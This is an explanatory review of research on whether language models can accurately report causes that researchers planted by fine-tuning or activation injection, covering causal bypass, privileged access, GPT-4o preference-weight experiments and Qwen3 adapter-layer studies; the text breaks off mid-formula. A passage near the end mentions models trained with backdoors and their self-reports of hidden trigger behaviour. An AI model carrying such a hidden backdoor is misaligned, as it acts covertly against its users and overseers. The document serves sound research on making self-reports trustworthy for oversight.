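# Testing language models' self-explanations against causes planted by fine-tuning or activation injection

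## What a planted cause is and what a correct report of it can prove

When a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is asked why it recommended one flat over another, it gives a reason, usually a sensible one. This answer is a self-report, meaning a statement a model makes about its behaviour, its reasons or its internal state. Self-reports are hard to check because ordinarily nobody knows the real cause. The model produced the recommendation through arithmetic over billions of numerical weights, and it learned how explanations sound from text in which people explain themselves. It could therefore give a convincing explanation without drawing on anything that happened inside it.

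Some researchers get around this by supplying the cause themselves. They train a preference or habit into a model, or add a concept to its internal activity while it runs, and then ask the model about it. A planted cause is a driver of behaviour that researchers put in on purpose, while a native reason is one that the model picked up in ordinary training and no researcher chose. When the cause is planted, researchers know beforehand what a true report would contain.

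The suspicion that explanations may be invented is older than language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it mattered when the interviewers raised the possibility. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

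Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause them, and that they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Their evidence was that outside observers, who had only read descriptions of the experiments, predicted much the same explanations that participants gave. They conceded that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies cannot show that people are never accurate about their own thinking. But if they are even partly right, a true explanation does not prove that the speaker found it by introspection.

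### Plant, verify, ask

The detergent experiment resembles the later work on language models but has one weakness. The word pairs swayed only some students, so the researchers couldn't know what made any particular student say "Tide". In a language model, researchers can plant a cause strong enough to control most of the relevant choices, and they can ask the same model as many questions as they like.

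Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a finished model further on choices between two options, always rewarding the riskier one. No example labeled an option as risky or described the policy. They then checked that the training had worked by offering the model new choices and counting how often it gambled. This step matters because training can work only partly, and a self-report should be judged against what the model does rather than what the researchers intended. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) applied the same standard in *Self-Interpretability*, where they trained numerical preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored its reports against the preferences revealed by its later choices. Finally, Betley and colleagues asked their model about its attitude to risk in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contained none of the earlier choices. If a model that gambles in the new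 choices calls itself risk-seeking, its report is correct.

This kind of further training is called fine-tuning. Researchers often do it with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They can then turn the new behaviour on or off by attaching or detaching the adapter. A model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test methods on it is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

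The other way to plant a cause is to change the model's activations (the values inside the network as it processes text) while leaving its weights unchanged. Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers, and each layer reads from and adds to a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. A direction in the space of these vectors can represent a concept. To find one for "all caps", Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a concept vector. Concept injection adds this vector while the model works on something unrelated, changing the residual stream at some layer from $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is the injection strength. The researchers then ask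 the model whether it notices anything.

Fine-tuning plants a lasting disposition, so researchers ask the model what it tends to do. An injection lasts only while they add the vector, so they ask what is happening at that moment. Researchers don't need to check that an injected vector is present, as they do with a fine-tuned disposition, but they are much less certain of what the vector does to the model besides evoking the concept than of its presence.

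### Accuracy, grounding and privileged access

When the risk-trained model calls itself risk-seeking, its report is accurate because it matches the cause as measured independently in the model's choices. Some papers call this property faithfulness. Accuracy is the easiest property to measure, but it shows the least. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model. It gives this answer because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own architecture. A network with a different design would presumably give the same false answer if it were trained the same way.

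The transformer report lacks grounding. A self-report is grounded if it depends causally on the thing it describes, so that changing the thing changes the report. Grounding is one of Lindsey's criteria for introspective awareness, and in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outsider could not get from the same inputs and outputs. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model's way of finding out must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A report can be correct and caused by the state it describes without showing privileged access. In the paper's example, a patient wakes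 up, reads the thermometer that someone else has used on him, and correctly announces that he has a fever. His temperature caused the announcement by way of the thermometer, but anyone else in the room could have read it and said the same.

Song and colleagues tested whether language models can report their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Earlier work had counted it as a light form of introspection when a model judged from a sentence it had just written whether its temperature was high or low. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Testing for privileged access by comparing a model with an outsider goes back to *Looking Inward* (Binder,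 Chua and colleagues, 2024), which found that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

### Four routes to a correct report

The risk-trained model could reach "I am risk-seeking" by guessing from common sense, by reading its own earlier outputs, by a causal bypass, or by registering its own preference for risk. The word "introspection" suggests the last of these, and the experiments need controls for the other three.

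If a planted cause is what anyone would expect, a model can report it correctly by guessing. A model trained to prefer large flats to small ones could report that preference just by knowing what people like. Researchers can control for this by planting causes that common sense cannot predict. With risk, they can train a second model to avoid it. If the bold model and the cautious model both describe themselves correctly, no single stock answer can explain both reports. Plunkett and colleagues drew their preferences at random, so a model was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. But fine-tuning may leave some of a model's old, conventional preferences in place, and the model could still guess those. To rule this out, they put the same questions to the original model, before any fine-tuning. If its answers fit the fine-tuned model's choices badly, guessing cannot explain much of the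 fine-tuned model's accuracy.

A model can also infer its tendencies from what it has just done. After it has chosen ten gambles in one conversation, it can conclude that it likes gambling, as anyone reading the conversation could. Asking in a fresh context removes this evidence. A fresh context is not enough in an injection experiment, because the model has to be asked while the vector is active, and its own words may then reveal the concept. The report therefore counts only if the model makes it before the concept has appeared in its output.

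### The causal-bypass argument

Neither control rules out the causal bypass. The term comes from a post on the forum LessWrong by Morris and Plunkett (2025), who also worked on the preference study, titled *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. The post starts from the standard test for grounding, which is to change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it. The test is meant to show that the intervention changes the state, which in turn changes the report. But the intervention can also change the report along a separate path, making the report true even though the state did nothing to produce it.

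In the running example, training on risky choices may give the model a taste for risk and also a stored fact, "I am risk-seeking". If only the taste were removed, the model would still have the stored fact and report it.

Morris and Plunkett find the same structure in quite different kinds of experiment, where the planted cause may produce a correct report directly. In some, researchers slip a hint into a prompt and check whether the model admits to using it. The hint may enter the model's reasoning and separately prompt the model to mention it. In others, researchers inject a vector for "bread", and the model answers that it is thinking about bread. It may have noticed something about its own state, or the vector may simply have made it talk about bread. The experimenters were already aware of this possibility. Betley and colleagues had written that reports and behaviour might match because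 the training data produced both, and Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether their models introspect.

As a remedy, Morris and Plunkett propose looking for an intervention that changes an internal state and could not plausibly lead to a correct report except through that state. When they wrote, they thought only half of one experiment, Lindsey's, qualified. An "all caps" vector is unrelated to the idea of having received an injection, so it is hard to see how it could make a model say "yes, I detect an injected thought" unless the model had detected the disturbance. Naming the concept afterwards is much weaker evidence, for the same reason as in the bread example.

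In the discussion below the post, a reader called Derek disputed even that half. He imagined a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into his play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes, because that lets the patient go on to mention an aardvark. An injected vector might similarly incline the model to bring up a concept, and the model might say "yes" because that is the natural way to introduce it, without recognizing the injection. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and added a warning to their post. Lindsey then ran a quick follow-up in which the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that "yes" was no longer the only way to bring one up, and got similar results. Derek called this decent evidence but still wanted more experiments.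 That seems about right, because the follow-up weakens his explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Morris and Plunkett admit that their remedy relies on judging what an intervention could plausibly do, since no one can yet change one state in a model and guarantee that nothing else changes. They think the problem is worth the effort because, in safety work, self-reports matter most in situations that nobody foresaw. Training can give a model stored facts about itself only for situations that somebody foresaw, whereas a report that depends on the state itself could, in principle, stay accurate in unforeseen ones.

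In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on risky or safe choices in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. An adapter on a single layer did as well as adapters on all layers, and what it added to the model's activations pointed in almost the same direction at every word. The adapter was in effect adding a steering vector, a fixed vector like the one used in concept injection. When they trained such a vector directly, without fine-tuning, the model identified itself as risky or safe at least as well as it had after fine-tuning.

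The interpretation depends on what counts as the "preference". If the push towards risk is the preference, then removing it should remove both the gambling and the self-description, and the report is in a sense grounded. But the result also looks uncomfortably like the bread case, because one push towards the concept of risk changes the model's choices and, separately, the words it uses about itself. Either way, it is probably too simple to say that this model stores a sentence about itself apart from the behaviour.

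### What would show that a model registers the state

The most direct test is to overwrite the state and see whether the model's report changes to match. Nobody knows how to do this cleanly for a taste for risk, because it would require changing the preference without changing anything else the training did. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, therefore used much simpler states, such as the activation of a single neuron, which they could set to any value. They trained small models to report such values and scored the reports twice, once on ordinary text and once after replacing the true value with another. A model that does well on ordinary text but badly after the replacement is relying on clues that accompany the value, which is called a causal bypass. The opposite result suggests that the model reacts to something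 odd and cannot read the value in normal conditions. Only success on both tests supports the claim that the model reports the value itself. Models given ordinary explanation training (fine-tuning on examples of correct self-reports) mostly showed the bypass pattern. Training on replaced values as well removed much of it.

For some critics, even success on both would not be enough. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, hold that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense, because a state can cause a report without the model representing that state as its own. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable and directly caused by the state, yet nothing in the rule monitors the state as such. Distinguishing this rule from real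 self-monitoring requires evidence about how the model works internally, in addition to its answers. How much the distinction matters depends on the use. The threshold rule could be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a model has become reckless, provided it kept working in untested situations.

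## Random preference weights trained into GPT-4o

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to 500 random preference weights, then asked both models to state the weights. This is harder than asking a model whether it is bold or cautious, which it could get right half the time by guessing. They also asked about preferences the models already had, so the study covers native reasons as well as planted causes.

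### A hundred characters with arbitrary tastes

The 500 numbers are preference weights for 100 characters, five for each. Each character always chooses between two items of the same kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. A character's options always differ on the same five attributes, which for condos include floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random, with every value from -100 to +100 equally likely. A character with a large positive weight on ceiling height prefers high ceilings, one with a large negative weight prefers low ceilings, and one with a weight near zero has little preference.

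All the characters choose by the same rule. It first rescales each attribute so that the lowest value in its range becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, because square feet and decibels cannot otherwise be added together. It then multiplies each rescaled value by the character's weight and adds up the five results. For an option with attribute values $x_1, \dots, x_5$ and a character with weights $w_1, \dots, w_5$, the score is

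$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \, \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

and the character takes the option with the higher score.

The table below shows one worked choice with invented numbers. Suppose condos range from 500 to 2,000 square feet. Condo A has 1,700, so its rescaled floor area is (1,700 - 500) / 1,500 = 0.8.

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A, rescaled | Points for A | Condo B, rescaled | Points for B |
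|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | -70 | 0.8 | -56 | 0.2 | -14 |
| Ceiling height | +20 | 0.7 | +14 | 0.3 | +6 |
| Natural light | +50 | 0.6 | +30 | 0.5 | +25 |
| Walkability | -30 | 0.9 | -27 | 0.4 | -12 |
| Quiet | +90 | 0.4 | +36 | 0.5 | +45 |
| Total | | | -3 | | +50 |

Macbeth chooses condo B because he cares most about quiet and dislikes space and walkability. Many buyers would prefer A, which is larger and brighter, has higher ceilings and is in a more walkable neighbourhood.

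The training example built from this choice would contain only the two descriptions and the answer "B", not the weights. A single example reveals little about the weights, since any that give B the higher score would fit it. The models saw 50 choices for each character, or 5,000 in all, which narrows the possibilities a good deal. But no number of choices could reveal the overall size of a character's weights, because doubling all five would double both scores and leave every choice the same. The examples can therefore teach a model only which attributes Macbeth likes or dislikes and how much each matters relative to the others.

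These weights govern the model's own choices whenever it plays Macbeth, but a model reporting them may still be describing the character rather than itself. It might have learned them as facts about a fictional shopper, the way it learns other facts about fictional people. The team used characters partly to keep the hundred sets of preferences apart, and partly because developers often train chatbots to deny having preferences. The team has since run similar experiments in which the model chooses for itself, with similar results.

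### Recovering the weights from choices

Before asking for any reports, the researchers had to find out what the models had learned. Each model made 50 new choices for every character, each in its own context. The researchers then fed these choices into a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how several factors affect an either-or outcome. Leaving aside any constant term, it assumes that

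$$\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_5 d_5$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two options on attribute $i$, as a fraction of that attribute's range. In the condo example, the difference is 0.6 for floor area and -0.1 for quiet. If the model keeps turning down the larger condo when the other attributes are about equal, the regression will find a negative $\beta$ for floor area. The five $\beta$ values are the weights in use, meaning the weights that best account for what the model actually chose. The weights that the researchers drew at the start are the target weights.

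The two sets agreed well, with a correlation of .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlations may fall short of 1 for at least three reasons. Fifty either-or choices measure five weights only roughly. The models may have kept some of their earlier preferences, such as one for large condos. And some characters happened to draw small weights throughout, which the models could not learn from the choices. Atkinson and colleagues, who later repeated the task on the open Qwen3 models, avoided this last problem by rescaling each character's weights so that the largest always has an absolute value of 100.

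### How accurate the reports were

To collect a report, the researchers showed the model two options, as they would for a choice, but told it to keep its decision to itself and answer only with how heavily it believed it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from -100 to 100. They wanted the model to be in the middle of deciding, without a stated decision from which it could infer the weights. They collected ten reports per character, each in a separate context, and averaged them after dropping any that left out an attribute or made one up.

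The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at .54 for GPT-4o (95% interval .47 to .62) and .50 for GPT-4o-mini (.42 to .59). These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The correlation of .54 means that GPT-4o's reports account for 29% of the variance (.54 squared) in the weights it was using. The other 71% is error or noise, though some of the noise must come from the regression. If both sets of numbers followed a normal distribution centred on zero, a correlation of .54 would also mean that the reports get the direction of a preference right, such as whether Macbeth likes or dislikes large condos, about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate is rough because the real numbers don't follow that distribution exactly.

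Correlation also cannot detect some errors. Suppose the Macbeth in the table halved all his weights and added 30 to each. He would report -5 for floor area, 40 for ceilings, 55 for light, 15 for walkability and 75 for quiet. His report would correlate perfectly with the true weights, although it turns a dislike of walkable neighbourhoods into a mild liking. Halving the weights is acceptable because choices do not determine their overall size, but adding 30 is a real mistake because zero separates wanting more of something from wanting less. If a model made the same shift for every character, the published figures would not fall.

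Those figures also pool all 500 weights, so a model that reported the weights accurately for some characters and very poorly for others could get the same score as one that reported them moderately well for every character.

### How far guessing could go

The untrained versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered the same questions, and the correlations between their reports and the weights the trained models actually used were only .10 and -.01, respectively. This comparison is stronger evidence against guessing than the randomness of the target weights. Nobody can guess a random target, but the researchers scored the reports against the weights the trained models used, which reflect more than the targets.

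The targets correlate with GPT-4o's weights in use at .84, so they account for about 71% of the variance in those weights. In the worst case, the remaining 29% would consist entirely of leftover common-sense preferences. A report that captured these preferences perfectly but contained no information about the targets would correlate with the weights in use at $\sqrt{0.29}$, or .54, which is the most that guessing could achieve. GPT-4o's reports also correlated with the weights in use at .54. For GPT-4o-mini, the limit is .49 and the observed correlation was .50.

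The match is presumably a coincidence, because much of the remaining 29% must be measurement noise, which nobody can guess, and the untrained models fell far short of the limit. The second experiment mostly rules out the objection that these models are poor guides to what common sense could achieve, since a model may have conventional tastes and still be bad at putting them into numbers. That objection would deserve some weight if .54 and .50 were the only results.

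### Training on fifty correct reports

In the second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues gave explanation training to the models that had already learned the preferences. Each of the 50 training examples covered a different character and paired the request for weights with a correct answer. The researchers tested the models on the other 50 characters, then repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped and averaged the results.

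Accuracy rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports now accounted for about 55% of the variance in the weights in use, up from between 25% and 29%. On the rough calculation used above, the models would get the direction right about 77% of the time. These correlations are well above the limits of .54 and .49 that a perfect guesser of leftover preferences could reach, so the reports must contain information about the random targets.

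The model cannot have learned information about these weights from the 50 examples, which concern different characters with independently drawn weights, so it must have learned it from the choices in the first round of training. Explanation training then made the information easier for the model to retrieve, or easier to express on the scale provided. Improved retrieval would be the more interesting result, but the rise in accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

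Plunkett and colleagues deliberately used the target weights as the "correct" answers in these examples, although the weights in use would have been more accurate self-reports. Suppose Macbeth's target for floor area is -70, but the model ends up using -50 because it keeps some of its ordinary preference for space. If this example and others like it gave the weights in use as the answers, the model could learn to shift its reports towards common-sense preferences. It would then score better on the test characters without any better access to its own preferences. Because the targets are random, training on them does not teach this shift.

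A drawback of this solution is that a model trained to answer -70 when it uses -50 is learning to report the weight its training examples implied, which differs slightly from the one it uses. The target weights and the weights in use are so similar that learning to report either would raise the score. One could separate the two by checking which the reports follow on the attributes where they differ most. Plunkett and colleagues scored the reports only against the weights in use, so their results don't show which the model learned to report. The difference would matter in practice because developers would most want a self-report when training had failed to produce the behaviour they intended.

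### Preferences that nobody trained in

The third experiment used 100 new characters, each with a new kind of choice, for whom the models had received no preference training. For example, a model had to choose which of two breakfast cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. It could rely only on its existing ideas about cereal and Valjean, so the weights behind these choices count as native reasons. Each model made 100 choices per character, and the researchers estimated the weights by regression as before. They compared the models' reports before and after explanation training, which this time used examples from all 100 original characters.

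Accuracy on native weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers estimate with 95% probability that the average gain was between .21 and .35. None of the training examples mentioned Valjean or cereal. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improves the models' ability to explain their decisions more generally, including decisions based on preferences that weren't fine-tuned into them.

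This result is the most relevant to reasons that nobody planted, but its controls are weaker. The weights for the first 100 characters were random, whereas native weights are largely what common sense would predict, such as a preference for quiet vacuum cleaners. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their untrained Qwen3 models already gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, and they suspect that common sense guided both the reports and the choices.

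Before explanation training, the models reported their native weights slightly less accurately than their planted ones. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because if common sense made native preferences easy to report, those reports should have been the more accurate ones. But the models may have had the right information and used the scale badly.

The wording of the request for weights makes it easy to leave out minus signs. The phrase "how heavily" sounds like a question about importance, and the request does not explain what a negative number means. One of the paper's example prompts offers Jason Bourne two central vacuum systems that differ in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. A model might use weights of 80, -70, 50, 40 and 90 for these (the numbers are again invented) but report 80, 70, 50, 40 and 90, because noise mattered a lot.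 This answer correlates with the true weights at only .22, and adding one minus sign would make the correlation perfect. A few dozen examples with negative numbers for unwanted attributes could teach the model to add the sign without improving its knowledge of itself.

Better use of the scale could also explain part of the gain on planted weights. But the model still needs to know whether this Macbeth likes or dislikes large condos, which it can only have learned from the training choices. In the native case, anyone could guess that noise counts against a vacuum cleaner.

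*Don't Ask* (2026), which studies models' numerical ratings of their own affective states, gives another reason for caution. Steering a model's activations along an affective direction changed its rating as expected, so the ratings did depend on something internal. But a rating was often more closely associated with another concept's probe (a classifier that reads the concept from the activations) than with the probe for the state it was supposed to measure. If something similar happens with preferences, a model's number for "filtration efficiency" may partly reflect a general sense that filtration is good. That sense would often give the right answer for native weights but would be useless for randomly drawn ones.

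### Controls that would test the native result

The paper doesn't report two further controls that would help. One is to run the explanation training with scrambled examples, in which each character is given another character's weights. These examples would still teach the model how to use the scale, including its negative half, but not how to report its own weights correctly. If accuracy on native weights rose nearly as much as it did with correct examples, the gain would have little to do with self-knowledge.

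The other control compares GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini. Both models made choices for the same new characters and reported their weights for them. If GPT-4o-mini's reports predicted GPT-4o's choices as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, shared common sense would be enough to explain the result. If GPT-4o's own reports predicted its choices better, that would suggest they contained information specific to GPT-4o. This comparison would require pairing the existing numbers differently, but no new training.

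According to Singh and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explain their own internal features and causal structure better than other models can. They add that this is expected, because a second model must first translate activations from a format it doesn't use. That objection would be weaker for preference weights, which a second model could try to predict from an ordinary description of the choice. The result about internal features also doesn't show whether GPT-4o can accurately report its own preference weights.

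A more basic difficulty with measuring native weights is that nobody knows whether a model picks Valjean's cereal by adding up five weighted attributes. A weighted sum correctly describes the trained characters' preferences because the researchers built them that way, but for Valjean the model might reject any cereal above a certain price and ignore the other attributes. The regression would still return five numbers, and an accurate report of the real procedure could score badly against them. The request also names the five attributes in advance, so the model never has to work out which features of the options influenced it, which is usually what someone wants to know when they ask a chatbot why it recommended a flat.

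### The comparison with people

Plunkett and colleagues write that the best correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about .80, which is close to what their trained models achieved. The figure comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Across five studies, participants chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's procedure from the choices and compared it with the description. Accuracy varied substantially between people, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

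The human and model results are only loosely comparable. People in these studies were reporting their own preferences, so the fairest match is the third experiment, where the trained models reached correlations of .71 and .70. Those correlations account for about half of the variance, while a correlation of .80 accounts for 64%. The participants had also just made the choices they were describing and could have inferred their preferences from memory, whereas the models gave each report in a fresh context. The .80 figure is also the highest on record, not a typical one. A correlation of around .7 still seems respectable by this comparison, but that doesn't show that models and people arrive at their reports in the same way, and common sense may have helped both.

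### Whether the reports come from looking inward

Singh and colleagues call the experiment with random weights "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They agree that the models could not have worked out the planted weights from common sense or from their own earlier answers. But they point out that anyone who can watch the model choose can estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did, so the model has privileged access only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation.

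Song and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires a model to beat any method that a third party could use with the same amount of computation. Each report in the study is an average of ten answers. An outsider could use the same ten queries to ask the model for ten choices instead, and ten well-chosen pairs of condos would reveal quite a lot about the five weights. Plunkett and colleagues did not test how well such an outsider would do. Given that the reports started at about .5, it is far from obvious that the model would do better.

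Plunkett and colleagues call the second round of fine-tuning "introspection training", but they acknowledge that a causal bypass is possible, since preference training may have instilled, as a side effect, a disposition to report the weights.

A small experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes the side effect easier to believe. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions to give arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its responses. They never trained it on questions about itself, but when asked "What will my first word likely be?", it tended to name the labels it had learned to produce. Restricting its answers to the 50 possible labels made the task easier, and a one-word label is much simpler than five weights. Still, the result shows that training on outputs alone can affect how a model answers questions about those outputs. The researchers attribute this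 simply to the model learning to associate the trained answers with the questions about them.

The third experiment partly avoids this problem. Preference training contained no choices by Valjean, so it cannot have instilled reports of Valjean's weights. But the model's original training may have supplied both the preference and the description. A model that has read many reviews praising crunchy cereal may choose crunchy cereal and also say that crunchiness matters. Common sense could therefore explain the reports of native preferences. It cannot explain the reports of planted ones, but preference training may have instilled those.

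Asking GPT-4o more questions would probably not settle this. A better test would be to disable a preference inside the model and check whether the model still reports it, but that requires access to the model's weights, which OpenAI does not publish for GPT-4o.

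## Where trained preferences are stored when models report them correctly

Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen3 models, so Atkinson and colleagues could repeat the preference task on them and look for internal differences between models that report their preferences correctly and models that don't. They trained LoRA adapters for models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on choices made by 100 characters. They didn't train any of the models on preference reports.

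Models of every size learned to choose according to the target weights, with correlations of about .9 between the targets and the weights they used. Most of the models had reported their weights with better-than-chance accuracy before training, but this accuracy collapsed during training, and only the 32B model's began to recover. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative accuracy, which means that their reports tended to reverse the preferences they acted on. For example, such a model might avoid noisy washing machines when choosing for Gregor Samsa but tend to report that Samsa likes noise.

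Accuracy may collapse simply because the model's reports stay the same while training changes its choices. A model that keeps giving the conventional answer, that quiet machines are better, will become less accurate once it is trained to choose by arbitrary preferences. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a case in which the reports themselves got worse. Fine-tuning raised a model's compliance with constraints, such as leaving certain ingredients out of a dish, from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing them on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. But the model could hardly list its constraints even before fine-tuning, so the score had little room to fall.

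### Accurate reports arrived late

Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings on the 32B model and studied the best run in detail. They compared two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Between step 1,000 and step 3,000, the match between the model's choices and the targets rose from .82 to .92, while the match between its reports and its choices rose from about .25 to .83.

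At 32 examples per step, Qwen3-32B had been trained on roughly 320 choices per character by step 1,000 and 960 by step 3,000. GPT-4o's reports had reached .54 after training on a set of 50 choices per character. The two training set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but Qwen3-32B seems to have needed far more training on choices before it could report its preferences.

The researchers picked this run based on the average of its choice score and report accuracy at step 2,000, so report accuracy influenced which run they studied, although it wasn't used in training. The .83 is a real result, but it comes from favourable settings and may not be typical.

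Results from Google's Gemma-4 also suggest that the settings matter. Among 15 sampled training runs on a small and a 31B version, only 31B runs combined a choice score of at least .9 with a report accuracy of at least .8. All the other runs with high choice scores had a report accuracy of .3 or less. No Gemma-4 run showed the delay seen in Qwen3-32B. Either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) likewise found no long delay for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The rate of correct self-reports stayed near zero until the model had learned its backdoor, then jumped above 50%. The delay may well be specific to some models and settings. There is more support for the finding that two models can choose equally well but differ greatly in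 their reports, since it holds in both model families.

Even in Qwen3-32B, the delay depends on whether the model reasons before answering. All the figures so far come from a mode in which it answers immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same checkpoints reason in writing first, report accuracy stayed comparatively high throughout, without the early collapse. This was a single run without error estimates, but it suggests that the early checkpoint had the information and couldn't use it in an immediate answer.

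### Earlier layers and better reports

The order of a transformer's layers may explain this. Each word passes through the layers in sequence, so layer 40 can use what layer 30 has written to the residual stream but not what layer 50 will write. If the part of the network that puts preferences into words is around layer 40, it can't use a preference stored at layer 50, though that preference can still affect the choice between "A" and "B". Written reasoning could get around this, because the model processes its own text starting from the first layer, so a late preference could influence the report through that text. An outsider reading the same reasoning might then give the same report.

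Atkinson and colleagues looked for such a difference in location by removing the 32B model's adapter from some of its 64 layers. They removed it either from all layers before a given point or from all layers after it, and repeated this for different points in the network. Each time, they measured how well the choices and reports still matched the targets. They roughly located the preferences at the layer where a score had made half of its total change. These halfway points were 5 to 6 layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. The preferences in Gemma-4's accurate 31B adapter were also in relatively early layers.

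Other things may have changed between the two checkpoints, so the researchers also directly controlled which layers could store the preferences. Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences accurately when they trained an adapter on all 40 of its layers. They then trained new adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. The models with adapters on the first 10, 15 or 20 layers reported their preferences much more accurately and still chose well, with correlations of at least .75.

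A model with a smaller adapter might conceivably report its preferences more accurately just because the adapter is smaller. To check, the researchers trained adapters on only the later layers. An adapter on the last 20 layers covers as many layers as one on the first 20, but the model's reports had an accuracy of about zero. Adapters on the last 5, 10 and 15 layers did no better. This is the study's best evidence that location affects accuracy, because the researchers chose the location themselves. But it comes from one model of one size, and an adapter confined to early layers may also learn a different kind of representation there.

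The reversed experiment may help explain the negative accuracy of the 4B and 8B models. Accuracy fell below zero when the trainable part of the 14B model ran from layer 5, 10 or 15 to the end. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the full 14B model learns both an early representation that supports accurate reports and a late one that doesn't, while the smaller models learn only the late kind. This might explain why the reports are poor, but not why they would be the wrong way round rather than uninformative.

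The negative scores could also be due to chance. The researchers scored these models on a fixed sample of 32 characters, whose random targets may happen to contradict common sense. A model that kept reporting conventional preferences would then score below zero. But if so, all the adapters on later layers should have scored about equally badly, and some were negative while others were near zero. The researchers don't explain the negative scores.

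### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

If a model can report its preferences accurately only when they are stored where its reporting mechanism can use them, an accurate model should rely on the same parts of its adapter both to make choices and to report its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues tried to detect this overlap without checking whether the reports were true.

The researchers needed many models with accurate reports and many with inaccurate ones that were otherwise as alike as possible. They froze the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and used each as a backbone for further training. They then trained much smaller adapters on each backbone for 24 steps, each on the choices of one new character. Each pair had one adapter from each backbone, with the same character, data, settings and starting values. The researchers kept only the 32 pairs in which both adapters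 chose well and nearly always gave their reports in the right format, and in which report accuracy was below .3 on the early backbone and above .9 on the late one.

Activation patching directly tests which components matter for a task. Researchers replace one component's output with its output under other conditions and see how the model's answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards. Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating all the effects together from gradients. A gradient measures how much the answer would change per small change in a component's output.

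Gradients can mislead when an effect has levelled off. A lamp that reaches full brightness halfway round its dial won't respond to a small turn at the top, although turning the dial to zero would put it out. Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the gradient at several points between the two conditions and averaging, a technique called integrated gradients. Atkinson and colleagues did the same at seven strengths of the small adapter between off and fully on. In slightly simplified notation, the score for component $i$ is

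$$a_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} c_i^{(k)} \, g_i^{(k)}$$

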